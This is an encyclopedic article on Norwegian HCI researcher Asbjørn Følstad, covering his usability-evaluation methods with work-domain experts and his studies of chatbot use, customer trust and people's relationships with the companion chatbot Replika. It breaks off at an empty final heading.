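# Asbjørn Følstad: career and research in human-computer interaction

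## Education, posts and collaborators

Asbjørn Følstad is a Norwegian researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. He works in Oslo at SINTEF Digital, part of the research organisation SINTEF, and his degrees are in psychology. He first studied how to find out whether software suits its users, then turned to chatbots around 2016. He now studies how people use and trust large language models, and how organisations can judge whether an AI system deserves trust.

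A few terms recur throughout Følstad's work. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can do what they want with a system. A tax website that gets every sum right still has poor usability if most visitors cannot find the form they need. A chatbot is a program that people converse with in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and generates language. Many chatbots now run on LLMs, but chatbots are much older than LLMs. Følstad had been working on chatbots for about six years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

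Følstad works at SINTEF, which describes itself as one of Europe's largest independent multidisciplinary research organisations, doing research and development for private and public clients. It reports 2,100 employees, 3,600 clients and a yearly turnover of 3.4 billion Norwegian kroner, but doesn't date these figures. Følstad's institute works on digital technology, from AI and robotics to microchips and cybersecurity, and SINTEF says its purpose is to put new knowledge into practice in products and services. Researchers at such organisations depend heavily on projects with outside funders and partners, so Følstad's projects are a better guide to his career than his job titles.

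### From Trondheim to a doctorate in Oslo

Følstad did his graduate studies in Trondheim. His degree was the cand. polit., an older Norwegian social science qualification at roughly master's level. In *Brukerne bestemmer* ("The users decide"), an April 2014 interview with Per Olav Solberg for the Norwegian psychologists' journal, he said that in Trondheim he had been interested in cognitive psychology, especially the relationship between humans and machines.

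He was publishing long before he had a doctorate. In October 2004, at a Nordic HCI conference in Tampere, Finland, he, Håvard Jørgensen and John Krogstie presented a paper on how public bodies involved users when they developed electronic services. It is the earliest of his works in the Interaction Design Foundation's bibliography, *Asbjorn Folstad*. Two years later he wrote with Ida Bark and Jan Gulliksen about how HCI practitioners wanted to evaluate their own work.

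Følstad defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo's Department of Psychology on 27 February 2014, a decade after the Tampere paper. Its exact title, according to the university's list of past defences, *Tidligere disputaser*, is "Users' design feedback in usability evaluation: Four empirical studies". Solberg's interview has a looser Norwegian title, which translates as "Usability in digital solutions". "Design feedback" means what users think about a system, including their suggestions for changing it, as distinct from recordings of what they do with it. The four studies were about how such feedback could improve digital products, mostly specialised ones made for a particular group of users.

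In the same interview, Følstad explained why he thought public websites were often harder to use than commercial ones. Online shops had learned to make their sites easier to use after the dot-com bubble burst in 2001, when it became clear that customers could not manage to buy things from them. A public agency will not go bankrupt if many people fail to find what they need on its site, and he believed this explained much of the difference. He added that the state also had reason to care about usability, since it wanted to handle more of its dealings with citizens digitally, and hard-to-use services waste everyone's time.

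This argument about incentives is sensible, but he offered no data for it, and the interview includes a counterexample. Solberg praised the Norwegian tax authority, which has no competitors either, for employing people who worked continuously on simplifying its services. Financial pressure may push an organisation towards usability, but a public body can evidently achieve it without that pressure.

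When asked why office software had so many functions that most people never used, Følstad named "feature creep", the gradual addition of functions to a product. He put much of the blame on the wish to satisfy users, which leads developers to add something for everybody until the product becomes hard to use. He said later versions of Microsoft Office had dealt with this by making the most common functions easiest to see, without removing the others.

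### Posts at SINTEF

The thesis and interview show that Følstad was at SINTEF by early 2014, but no public record, including SINTEF's page about him, gives his starting year. At that time he was a senior researcher in a department for web-based systems and services. He still had that title in 2017, when he and his colleague Petter Bae Brandtzaeg published an essay on chatbots in *interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

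He is now a chief scientist in SINTEF's department of Sustainable Communication Technologies. The SINTEF staff list that gives this title is undated, so the promotion is known only to have come after the 2017 essay. About a dozen of the 459 people on the list are chief scientists, and some of them also hold a management post.

The projects are easier to date. SINTEF names Følstad as its contact person for seven of them, with the years below.

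| Project | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | from 2017, no end year given | networks of people and machines |
| Human-Chatbot Interaction Design | 2017–2022 | conversation as a way of using digital services |
| Chatbots for Loyalty | 2018–2022 | chatbots |
| ETAPAS | 2020–2023 | ethical adoption of technology in public administration |
| BEST in Retail | 2021–2024 | business models and seamless transactions in retail |
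| THEMIS 5.0 | 2023–2026 | trustworthiness of AI that supports human decisions |
| FAITH | 2024–2028 | human trust in AI |

The description "contact person" does not show that Følstad led a project, but there is better evidence for two of the seven. According to his 2017 author's note, he coordinated HUMANE, which was funded under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme.

The other is Human-Chatbot Interaction Design. *Chatbots and the New World of HCI*, a 2017 essay by Følstad and Brandtzæg, identifies Brandtzæg as the project's coordinator, but SINTEF's project page names Følstad as project leader. The page is undated, though it gives the project's full run as 2017 to 2022. The likeliest explanation is that Følstad took over from Brandtzæg after the essay, but neither source mentions a handover.

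SINTEF contributed human-centred design to the project, and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of Agder, in southern Norway, contributed machine learning. The Research Council of Norway funded it. The researchers set out to address two problems. First, a chatbot has to work out what people mean when they can type or say anything to it. Second, its users differ in age, language and preferences, so it needs some model of each user, or it may serve some groups worse than others.

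The dates in the table show that Følstad, a chatbot researcher, was also working on ethics and trust before ChatGPT. ETAPAS, which has ethics in its full name, began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. THEMIS 5.0 began afterwards, in 2023, but under a European funding call from 2022. Følstad presented THEMIS 5.0 at a webinar in November 2024. His slides, *Ethics and Trust from a Human-Centric Perspective* (Følstad, 2024), list the settings in which the partners would try out their approach: predicting health risks for individual patients, running a port, and countering disinformation in the news media.

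He also has a smaller part in Fakespeak and NxtGenFake, two projects on the language of fake news. NxtGenFake deals with AI-generated disinformation. SINTEF lists several presentations from the two projects among his recent output, but does not name him as contact person for either.

### Brandtzaeg and Skjuve

Petter Bae Brandtzaeg (spelled Brandtzæg by SINTEF) is the collaborator who appears most often. Like Følstad, he has a doctorate from the University of Oslo, but his is in media and communications. He is a chief scientist in the same SINTEF department as Følstad and also has a post at the university. The two were writing together by 2008, when they and Jan Heim presented a conference paper in Portugal on how users' characteristics affected their experience of electronic government services.

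Their different interests help to explain the partnership. In the 2017 essay, Følstad lists his interests as HCI and human-centred design, and Brandtzaeg lists patterns of use and the implications of new information and communication technologies. Brandtzaeg had earlier worked on the digital divide, the gap between people who benefit from digital technology and those who do not. In 2011 he, Heim and Amela Karahasanovic, now another chief scientist in the department, published a typology of internet users in Europe. So Følstad was interested in whether people could get things done with chatbots, while Brandtzaeg wanted to know who would use them and what the consequences would be. By 2017 Brandtzaeg was also coordinating Social Health Bots, a project on whether chatbots could support young people with mental health problems.

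Følstad and Brandtzæg defined chatbots in that essay as "machine agents serving as natural-language user interfaces to data and service providers". This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it treats a chatbot as a way to use another service, such as a bank's help pages or a weather service. It fits poorly with a program that someone talks to for company.

Marita Skjuve, a research scientist in the same department, specializes in that second kind of use. In 2022 she was the first author of "A longitudinal study of human-chatbot relationships", with Følstad, Knut Inge Fostervold and Brandtzaeg, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show how relationships develop. Skjuve, Brandtzaeg and Følstad have since argued that people increasingly turn to AI for support they once sought from other people, a thesis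 they call "AI individualism".

### CONVERSATIONS, Dagstuhl and teaching

Følstad organises CONVERSATIONS, an annual international meeting on chatbot research, with Brandtzaeg and colleagues from several other countries. The sixth meeting took place in Amsterdam on 22–23 November 2022 and the seventh in Oslo on the same dates in 2023. If it has been annual from the start, the first was in 2017. Følstad is the first-named editor of the proceedings of both meetings, according to dblp's *Asbjørn Følstad*. His fellow editors include Effie Law, a professor at Durham University in Britain with whom he had already worked on usability evaluation, and Theo Araujo, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam.

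The ninth meeting was in Lübeck, Germany, on 12–13 November 2025, at the city's university of applied sciences. Until then CONVERSATIONS had been a workshop, a format that usually implies a small event with unfinished work. In their call for papers, which the International Society for Presence Research posted as ISPR's *Call*, the organisers announced that it would now be a symposium, "to reflect the high quality of papers and discussions at the event". (The heading of the same call still has "workshop".)

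The subject had also widened. The 2022 and 2023 proceedings are both titled *Chatbot Research and Design*. By 2025 the organisers had added "human-centred AI" to the event's name and were inviting papers on trustworthy AI, joint decision-making by people and AI systems, and the use of LLMs in business and government. Chatbot design was one of five topics. Følstad's own projects had taken a similar path, which might be expected since he was one of the organisers, though LLMs would have pushed any chatbot conference in that direction.

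The organisers planned to return to Amsterdam for the tenth meeting, on 23–25 November 2026, according to the call in *CONVERSATIONS 2026* on EasyChair, a conference submission service. They added a day for doctoral students to present unfinished work for comment. The call went out before the event, so it doesn't confirm that the meeting took place.

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Følstad joined other researchers at a seminar on trustworthy conversational agents, which include chatbots and voice assistants. It was held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where invited computer scientists meet to work on a single topic. He has also taught interaction with AI alongside his research at SINTEF.

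## Testing software with the people who know the work

Before he took up chatbots, Følstad spent about a decade on a practical problem in usability work. The specialists who check software often know little about the job it supports. They can spot a badly named menu in a hospital application, but a nurse can see that the application requires a patient's details in an order no ward follows, or omits something the next shift needs to know.

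Researchers elsewhere described the same problem. Chilana, Wobbrock and Ko (2010) found that usability professionals tried to teach themselves about complex fields, but their lack of formal expertise could still be a serious obstacle. Partnerships with experts from the field worked well if the experts were willing to become a real part of the usability team. Their paper *Designing Software for Unfamiliar Domains* says that software developers and user researchers often find that the insight they need comes only with years of experience in the field.

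Many usability specialists distrusted what users told them, even though asking the people who do the work is the obvious remedy. Jakob Nielsen, one of the best-known, made "don't listen to users" his first rule of usability. He argued that it is safer to watch users, because they forget what happened, rationalise what they did and say what they think the evaluator wants to hear. Følstad accepted the value of watching users, but wanted to know whether experienced workers' opinions could add to what watching them revealed.

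The four studies in his doctoral thesis are probably the four papers he published on this question between 2007 and 2013. He told Solberg that one of them concerned an application for nurses on hospital wards, who helped evaluate it early in its development. Under the older model, a customer's purchasing officer ordered a system without realising how little the customer knew about its own users' needs. The developers then built it with too little discussion, and the result often suited the staff badly.

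### Group-based expert walkthrough

In a usability inspection, reviewers examine a system for problems without observing test users. The reviewers are normally usability experts. In Følstad's group-based expert walkthrough, they are work-domain experts, people experienced in the work the system supports.

The evaluators follow a scenario, a realistic task divided into steps. They go through the steps individually and then discuss them as a group. At the end they discuss the system as a whole, rate the problems and suggest improvements. Aalto University's *Group-based expert walkthrough*, a guide to the method, describes it as cheap and easy, and says evaluators need no previous training. They can work from screenshots or paper sketches, so developers can hold a walkthrough before they have a working program. Recruiting the right people is the hard part, according to the guide.

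In a small pilot study, *The Effect of Group Discussions in Usability Inspections* (2008), Følstad examined what group discussion adds to individual inspection. Potential users of a music website wrote down the problems they expected, then discussed them in two group sessions. A quarter of the issues from the discussions were new. The groups also dropped or changed most of the individual predictions, and those they dropped were typically minor. Discussion therefore seems to serve partly to filter out minor issues, but the study had only two sessions, and the groups may have dropped some real problems.

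The main test of the idea had come a year earlier, in *Work-domain experts as evaluators* (2007). Følstad ran walkthroughs of three specialised applications, some with work-domain experts and some with usability experts. He counted the items (problems, design suggestions or both) that each group produced, and compared how severe they were and how much priority the developers gave them. Most comparisons of evaluation methods had counted problems, so using the developers' later decisions as a measure was new.

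The work-domain experts produced fewer items than the usability experts, but their items were more severe on average and developers gave them higher priority. Følstad concluded that work-domain experts' findings could have a high impact on development.

A group of experts can have the better average and still bring about fewer changes, because its list may be shorter. Suppose usability experts list 60 items and developers act on 20 percent of them, making 12 changes. If nurses list 30 items and developers act on half, the nurses' list leads to 15 changes. If developers act on only 30 percent, it leads to 9, although the nurses still have the better average. Følstad's result therefore supports asking work-domain experts, but it is a poor reason to stop asking usability experts. Developers' priorities are also an imperfect measure of quality, since developers may favour a request because it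 comes from the customer's own staff.

Still, a longer list of usability problems is not necessarily more useful. SINTEF tested four versions of a research database that four contractors had built to the same specification for Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. One version was the best on two of the three tasks, but its login was so bad that it got the lowest overall score. The researchers expected that a quick fix to the login would have made it the most usable version. Finding that one problem would have been more helpful than finding ten small ones.

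### How many nurses equal one usability expert?

Følstad next worked with software engineering researchers Bente Anda and Dag Sjøberg on whether work-domain experts' predictions were correct. In *Usability Inspection* (2008), they compared 15 work-domain experts with 12 usability experts, all using the group-based walkthrough. They published the study in a journal as *The usability inspection performance of work-domain experts* (2010).

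They used two measures, with the results of user tests standing in for the full set of real problems:

- Validity is the number of real problems an evaluator reports, divided by everything the evaluator reports. It falls when there are many false alarms.
- Thoroughness is the number of real problems an evaluator reports, divided by all the real problems there are. It falls when the evaluator misses things.

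Work-domain experts and usability experts did equally well on validity, but the work-domain experts were less thorough. On average, it took two of them to match one usability expert. If the result carries over to hospitals, a hospital should learn about as much from four nurses as from two usability consultants.

The median work-domain expert found 25 percent of the real problems. When the researchers pooled the separate lists of seven experts, the figure rose to 70 percent. Validity, the share of reported problems that were real, was about 60 percent. In a system with 40 real problems, a typical expert would find 10 of them and also report about 7 false alarms, which the developers would have to sort out. Seven experts together would find 28 of the real problems.

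If each of the seven nurses had an independent 25 percent chance of spotting any given problem, all seven would miss it about 13 percent of the time (0.75⁷), and together they would find around 35 problems. They found fewer because they tended to notice the same ones. Adding more nurses helps, but there will still be some problems that almost none of them notice.

The practitioners Andrew Wirtanen and Colin Butler made a similar criticism in *All Together Now*. They credited Følstad's method with reducing the "evaluator effect", the tendency of different reviewers to find different problems and disagree about how serious they are. But they warned that experts in the work may not know good usability practice and are less likely to spot problems that non-expert users would have. Someone who has used a clumsy system for ten years may no longer notice its flaws.

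Wirtanen and Butler preferred a mixed group of three to ten people, with usability experts and work-domain experts going through the system together. This seems a sensible response to Følstad's results, since the two kinds of expert notice different things. Their evidence was thin, though. Clients seemed more receptive, and in one session a developer began fixing problems during the meeting, but they had not measured how many problems clients went on to fix.

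### Cooperative usability testing

A more basic limitation of the walkthrough is that nobody watches a user at work. Cooperative usability testing combines watching users with discussion. Erik Frøkjær and Kasper Hornbæk of the University of Copenhagen proposed the method in 2005, and Følstad later studied it with Hornbæk.

A session alternates between interaction and interpretation phases. In the interaction phase, the participant carries out a task, usually while thinking aloud, and the moderator stays nearly silent. In the interpretation phase, they review what happened and discuss where the participant had trouble and why. Keeping the phases separate matters because a moderator who asks questions during the task changes how the participant behaves.

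Følstad and Hornbæk (2010), in *Work-domain knowledge in usability evaluation*, tried the method in two development projects. One project redesigned a handheld application for travelling salespeople, and the other developed a new system for emergency vehicles. The participants did these jobs themselves, and the researchers compared the issues found in each kind of phase.

The interpretation phases produced explanations and redesign ideas for problems the researchers had already seen during the tasks, as well as a substantial proportion of new issues. Many of the new issues were about missing functions and the needs of the organisation. These are hard to discover by watching someone perform a set task, because a paramedic can complete every step correctly with a system that lacks something the ambulance service needs. The developers' feedback indicated that issues from the discussions affected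 development about as much as issues from observation did.

The same two projects also compared the walkthrough, which did worse. According to SINTEF's report on the work, *FLAMINKO* (2009), the walkthrough might be worth recommending as a low-cost method, but it missed important issues that user tests revealed. Cooperative testing looked preferable even to regular usability testing. The results were consistent across both projects, but that is a small basis for a general ranking.

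The report also raised doubts about how HCI researchers measured validity. They commonly used user tests to decide which predicted problems were real. But if a salesperson says the application needs a function it doesn't have, a test limited to tasks the application already supports can't confirm that the function is needed. The researchers would then count a correct observation as a false alarm. This makes the 60 percent figure from the study with Anda and Sjøberg hard to interpret, because some of the supposed false alarms may have been real problems.

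British civil servants have since used cooperative testing with expert users of immigration systems, and they are more cautious about the discussions. The Home Office's *Using ‘cooperative usability testing’ with our expert users* (2022) recommends short tasks, because the discussion depends on the user's memory, and a dedicated note-taker who understands the service. Sessions take longer than ordinary tests, and some experts feel uncomfortable commenting on the design. The civil servants advise basing findings only on what the task phase confirms, since users may misremember and the moderator may steer them. They still found the discussions extremely useful for learning about expert users' needs.

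A team that applied that rule strictly would discard the new issues that Følstad and Hornbæk considered one of the method's main benefits. The Home Office is right that an opinion voiced in a discussion isn't proof of a problem, but a team can check a claim about a missing function, for instance by asking colleagues who do the same job or by watching them work. It seems better to treat such claims as leads than to leave them out.

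### Domain exclusiveness

In 2011 Følstad used the term "domain exclusiveness" for how far knowledge of a field is confined to the people who work in it. This was his criterion for when testing with those people is worthwhile. Few usability experts have run a hospital ward or driven an ambulance, so evaluations of software for those settings have much to gain from people who have. Nearly everyone who designs software has used a calendar, so outside users can add little to an evaluation of calendar software.

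Other researchers' results fit this idea fairly well. Users of specialised systems have repeatedly raised issues particular to their field that other evaluation methods missed. In one comparison, online gamers found relatively more problems with gameplay in virtual worlds than usability experts did, while the experts found more problems with configuration. Two studies of general office tools, a spreadsheet and a program for electronic sticky notes, found no such advantage for users' feedback. The developers probably already knew how people used those tools. Two exceptions are too few to show how specialised a product must be before users' feedback has this advantage, and many products are only partly specialised. Tax returns, for example, are familiar to most people, but few know the rules for a fishing business.

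### Online feedback, and the objection from Ford and Jobs

Walkthroughs and cooperative tests take working time that nurses and paramedics can rarely spare. It is easier to collect comments from many people online. In *Social design feedback* (2013), Følstad, Hornbæk and Pål Ulleberg studied two design projects in which 250 participants commented on proposed designs in their own time. Participants could see and answer each other's comments, and in some groups a moderator from the development team joined in.

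Only 17 percent of the feedback was highly useful, and 21 percent contained a suggestion for a change. An active moderator made the feedback more useful. Letting participants see each other's comments had no effect on usefulness. This is a little surprising, given how much discussion had changed the results in the music website pilot. Perhaps people need to talk a problem through before they drop a weak idea, and a comment thread seldom makes them do that.

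Følstad told Solberg in 2014 that a large part of the input from an online forum in his doctoral research had been useless. This was no great problem for a team that could filter it, he said, but it could confuse people with no experience of involving users. He thought much work remained before anyone could say which evaluation methods were best. In a later study, *Design Feedback from Users Through an Online Social Platform*, development teams said that online feedback had given them ideas and a better understanding of users' needs, but that they missed direct contact with the users.

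His general position in the interview was that users know their own needs best. Large websites can learn about those needs from traffic data, he said, and he gave the Norwegian newspaper *VG* as an example. Many people found its front page chaotic, but it looked that way because of what readers clicked on. A specialised application with a few hundred users produces too little data for that, so its developers depend more on users who take part directly. (Clicks are weaker evidence of needs than he allowed, since people also click on things they later wish they had skipped.)

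Solberg objected that Apple's Steve Jobs never asked customers what they wanted, and that Henry Ford supposedly said people would have asked him for better horses. Følstad replied that Ford and Jobs had a point about completely new products, which users have no basis for judging. But he said most innovation takes place within familiar technology, where he considered user involvement very important, as long as developers found suitable ways to do it.

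The reply is persuasive for the systems he had studied, because nurses and salespeople already used computers at work and could say what a new application lacked. It is less helpful when nobody can tell yet whether a product is an improvement on something familiar or a new kind of thing. Even then, the Ford story is only an argument against asking people for solutions. A rider who had never seen a car could still have told Ford that horses were slow and got tired. Much of what users contributed in Følstad's studies was similar knowledge of their own work.

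## From web pages to chatbots: customer service and companionship

Følstad's usability research dealt mostly with screens on which a nurse or salesperson had to find the right button. In their 2017 essay for *interactions*, Følstad and Brandtzæg argued that HCI specialists might soon have to design conversations instead of screens. Microsoft and Facebook had given developers tools for building chatbots in spring 2016, and tens of thousands of chatbots had since appeared on Facebook Messenger. Følstad and Brandtzæg thought most of them were useful or entertaining only to a tiny group, possibly just their developers. Even Google Assistant, which they thought the best, soon lost track of a conversation. But the big technology companies expected people to move from websites and apps to messaging services, and if that happened, HCI would have to change.

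In a follow-up article, *Chatbots*, Brandtzaeg and Følstad attributed the sudden interest in chatbots to large advances in AI and people's move from social networks to messaging apps.

### From screens to conversations

The designer of a web page decides what visitors see and where they can click. A chatbot's window is nearly blank, so users cannot see what it offers. Følstad and Brandtzæg concluded that designers would spend less effort explaining what a system contains and more working out what the user needs. Designers would also have to plan for misunderstandings, because a chatbot will always misread some messages.

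They expected designers to shift their focus from single interfaces to whole services. If people use the same message window to chat with friends and book a restaurant, the restaurant can no longer stand out through the layout of its interface. It has to make the whole process convenient, at whatever point in a conversation the customer picks it up.

HCI also usually assumed one user with one device, and the essay argued that designers would have to consider networks of people and machines. Its example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 that learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours, users had taught it to produce insults. A usability test with one polite participant at a time would probably have missed the problem.

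They saw four opportunities for HCI researchers:

- **Digital divides:** Chatbots could help people who struggle with websites, though most chatbots still addressed everyone in the same way.
- **Conversation:** HCI researchers already studied how people recover from errors, and could apply this when a chatbot misunderstood someone.
- **User data:** People tell a chatbot what they want in their own words, so its logs reveal intentions that a record of clicks does not.
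- **Ethics and privacy:** Somebody might use chatbots to sway people's opinions in undesirable ways. The essay cited an estimate that machines wrote over a fifth of the tweets under the main hashtags of the 2016 US presidential election.

The essay's central expectation has held, since ordinary language is now a common way to use a computer, although this took LLMs and about five more years. The essay was wrong about where it would happen. Messaging apps did not replace websites, and in 2019 Google closed Allo, one of the two messaging services the essay named as likely new platforms for digital services. Norwegian banks and telecom companies mostly added chatbots to their own websites. The expected networks were also slow to arrive, since ChatGPT began as one person talking to one program. The warning about persuasion seems more relevant now than it did in 2017, when chatbots could barely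 hold a conversation and were even less able to persuade anyone.

### Why people used chatbots

According to Brandtzaeg and Følstad, nobody had yet asked chatbot users what they wanted. For *Why people use chatbots*, they surveyed Americans aged 16 to 55 in April 2017, with an open question about their main reason for using chatbots. They analysed 146 answers, some of which included more than one reason.

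The most common reason was productivity, given by 68 percent. These people wanted help or information quickly, without waiting on the phone or searching through text. Entertainment was mentioned by 20 percent, social reasons by 12 percent and curiosity about something new by 10 percent. About 5 percent preferred a chatbot to a human assistant. One of them said that with a chatbot "you won't feel stupid asking important questions". A few were lonely, including one who lived in the countryside with few people nearby to talk to.

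The researchers had started with 301 people who said they had used chatbots, but dropped 155 whose answers seemed to be about messaging apps in general. This was sensible, but they based the decision on the same open question that they used to measure motives. Someone who wrote "to chat when I'm lonely" could easily be mistaken for a person messaging friends, so the true share of social users may have been higher. The sample also consisted of early users, who tend to like new technology. *Why do people use ChatGPT?*, a later survey of 197 early ChatGPT users, again found productivity among the motives, along with newer ones such as creative work and learning.

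People wanted different things from chatbots, so designers needed a way to distinguish between types of chatbot. In *Different Chatbots for Different Purposes* (2019), Følstad, Skjuve and Brandtzaeg examined 57 well-known chatbots and identified two differences that mattered to design: whether the user or the chatbot leads the conversation, and whether the chatbot remembers the user between visits.

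| | Treats each visit as new | Builds a long-term relation |
|---|---|---|
| User leads | customer support | personal assistant, such as Google Assistant |
| Chatbot leads | selected news and other content | coach, such as the mental health chatbot Woebot |

Each type calls for a different design. A support chatbot should make it easy to enter a question and to say whether the answer helped. A personal assistant should end the conversation as soon as it has turned off the light or started the song. Woebot, by contrast, leads its users through a long programme of short daily sessions, for which the designers have written many of the possible replies in advance.

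The typology is useful for this purpose, but it leaves out what users want from their relationship with a chatbot. Følstad and his co-authors classed small-talk chatbots as user-led and listed the companion chatbot Replika among the long-term ones. By those definitions, Replika belongs to the same type as Google Assistant, although people confide in Replika and use Google Assistant to control their lights. LLMs have also blurred the types, since the same chatbot can answer a customer's question, coach someone and make small talk.

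### What made customers trust a chatbot

Before LLMs, a customer-service chatbot typically used a machine-learning model, trained on examples of customers' messages, to match each new message to an intent, such as "lost card". The chatbot then sent the stored reply for that intent. If the model picked the wrong intent, the customer got an answer to a different question.

For *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?* (2018), Følstad, Cecilie Bertinussen Nordheim and Cato Alexander Bjørkli interviewed thirteen users. Some of their reasons for trusting a chatbot were about the chatbot itself, such as whether it understood requests, gave useful answers and looked professional. Others were about its setting, including the company's brand, privacy and how much could go wrong.

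The same three researchers followed this with a questionnaire study, *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service* (Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli, 2019). They recruited people who had just finished talking to the chatbot of one of four Norwegian companies. The 154 participants kept in the analysis rated their trust and seven factors that might explain it, on scales from 1 to 7. They could also write what made them trust the chatbot, and 146 gave a meaningful answer.

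Together, the seven factors accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in trust. The table shows the main results. Nordheim and colleagues had no ratings for speed and brand, which came up only in the written answers.

| Factor | What it belongs to | Weight in explaining trust | Share who wrote about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | chatbot | 0.31 | 28% (correct answers alone) |
| Human-likeness | chatbot | 0.17 | 6% |
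| Speed | chatbot | no rating | 18% |
| Risk | provider and setting | −0.17 | 6% |
| Brand | provider and setting | no rating | 17% |
| General tendency to trust technology | user | 0.18 | no direct equivalent |

The weights are standardised regression coefficients, which compare people who differ on one factor but are alike on the others. If one customer rates a chatbot's expertise 1.7 points higher than another does, a typical difference in this sample, the model predicts that the first customer's trust will be about 0.4 points higher.

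Nordheim and colleagues' final model has five factors: the chatbot's expertise and speed, the risk and brand associated with its setting, and the user's tendency to trust technology. Expertise has strong support, coming first in both the ratings and the written answers. The choice between risk and human-likeness was much closer. Their weights were equal in size but opposite in sign, and nine people wrote about each. Risk met the usual threshold for statistical significance and human-likeness only just missed it, which is a weak reason to include one and leave out the other.

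Other interviews do support giving human-likeness a small role in customer service. In *Chatbots for Customer Service*, Følstad and Skjuve (2019) found that users cared far less about human-likeness than about getting efficient help with their enquiries. The interviewees also had realistic expectations of what a chatbot could do.

Brand is different because it can give customers a reason to trust a chatbot before they use it. Some participants in the questionnaire already trusted the company and assumed it had built a good chatbot. Customers might therefore tolerate a mediocre chatbot from a respected bank for a while, and an unknown firm could have trouble persuading anyone to use an excellent one.

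These were also easy conditions for trust. Participants rated risk at only 2.1 out of 7, and several wrote that they trusted the chatbot because they hadn't needed to give it personal information. The researchers invited people at the end of a conversation, so they probably missed many who had given up earlier. They also assumed some trust by asking, "What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?" One participant objected, "Trust is a concept I will not use on not-living things," but still thought a chatbot was fine for looking up a bank account number.

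The questionnaire can show what correlates with trust, but an experiment is better for finding out what causes it. In *Supporting mental health self-care discovery through a chatbot*, Moilanen, van Berkel and colleagues (2023) had 80 students search a collection of self-care methods. Half used a web page, and half used the same search tool within a chatbot conversation. The chatbot group gave lower ratings for security (3.9 against 4.6 out of 7) and integrity (4.25 against 5), but overall trust did not differ significantly. The two lower ratings are weak evidence, since the researchers compared twelve items and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that people trust a service more simply because they can talk to it.

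### Forming a relationship with Replika

Replika is a chatbot whose users give it a name and a gender and talk to it about whatever they like. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had the idea after a close friend died in a traffic accident. She first built a chatbot that resembled her friend, then let anyone create a companion.

For a study that Følstad co-authored, Skjuve interviewed eighteen people who had a close relationship with Replika. The eleven men and seven women had an average age of 36, according to SINTEF's *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*. She recruited them through places such as Facebook pages for Replika users. Most thought of Replika as a friend, while some described the relationship as romantic.

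Most of the Replika users had not been looking for a companion. They began out of curiosity, with superficial conversations, and gradually told Replika more about their feelings, families and problems. Because it seemed accepting and nonjudgmental, they shared secrets earlier than they might have with another person. After the relationship settled down, some talked to Replika less often, but it still mattered to them.

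This resembles social penetration theory, a psychological theory that people become close by gradually talking about more subjects (breadth) and more private ones (depth), as long as the rewards seem worth the drawbacks. But Replika has no private life to reveal in return. Skjuve concluded in her doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), that the theory may have to allow for such one-sided relationships.

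The interviewees mostly described benefits. Replika made them less lonely and helped them understand their own reactions, for instance when someone had upset them. One woman took up old hobbies again after Replika repeatedly encouraged her to. Another user became comfortable talking to Replika and then found it easier to talk to people. But some users sensed a stigma around such relationships, and Replika may have led some to withdraw from other people, though they did not see this as a bad thing.

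People who belong to a Replika group and volunteer for an interview about their relationship with the chatbot are likely to be satisfied with it. Skjuve and her colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing 25 new users over twelve weeks. Some relationships became close, but unpredictable behaviour and technical faults kept others from developing or ended them.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg looked more closely at what users revealed. Over twelve weeks, 28 new Replika users answered a biweekly questionnaire. They talked to the chatbot about subjects ranging from emotional problems to daily activities, though the range could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of disclosure was hard to judge from the subject, because users could find a chat about daily activities or a game of make-believe personal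 or even intimate. The researchers identified four ways depth could develop.

Some of the 28 were also among the 25 in the interviews, so the two groups were not independent. The three studies are good evidence of how a relationship with a chatbot can develop, but their samples are too small to show how often this happens or whether users are better off on average.

Følstad also studied what such a relationship is. For *My AI Friend* (2022), Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad interviewed 19 people about their friendship with Replika, because they thought friendships with AI might change how people understand friendship.

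Other researchers have been less positive about the effects. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed users' accounts of Replika and found that the features that helped people could also harm them. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it, in ways that resembled an unhealthy relationship between two people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, another companion service, linked using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. This does not prove that the chatbots caused the harm, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion, but it is a reason not to generalise from eighteen mostly contented interviewees.

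Skjuve worried most about the users' dependence on the company. One interviewee said she could never bring herself to delete her Replika, yet the company could change it, charge for it or withdraw it at any time. Some users in a later study had emotional breakdowns when a software update abruptly changed how their AI partners behaved, according to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*.

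### Is it the same kind of trust?

A customer who trusts a bank's chatbot expects it to give the right account number, while someone who tells Replika about a divorce wants a sympathetic hearing and may not have a question with a right answer. A reader could fairly object that these are different things, and that calling both "trust" makes Følstad's research look more unified than it is.

The objection is largely right. Skjuve's own thesis suggests dividing trust in a companion into a practical part, roughly whether it works properly, and an affective part, roughly whether the user feels safe with it. The customer-service questionnaire dealt almost entirely with the practical part, so its finding that expertise matters most should not guide the design of a companion. Similarly, the fact that warmth succeeded in Replika is a poor reason to make a bank's chatbot affectionate.

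But the same user often has both kinds of trust. In the 2017 survey, more than a third of those with social reasons for using chatbots also mentioned productivity. Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika also mix practical help with companionship, according to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study with about 200 survey participants and 30 interviews. Someone who has come to like a chatbot may then believe what it tells them about their tax return. Researchers should measure the two kinds of trust separately and also study how one affects the other.

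### The 2021 research agenda

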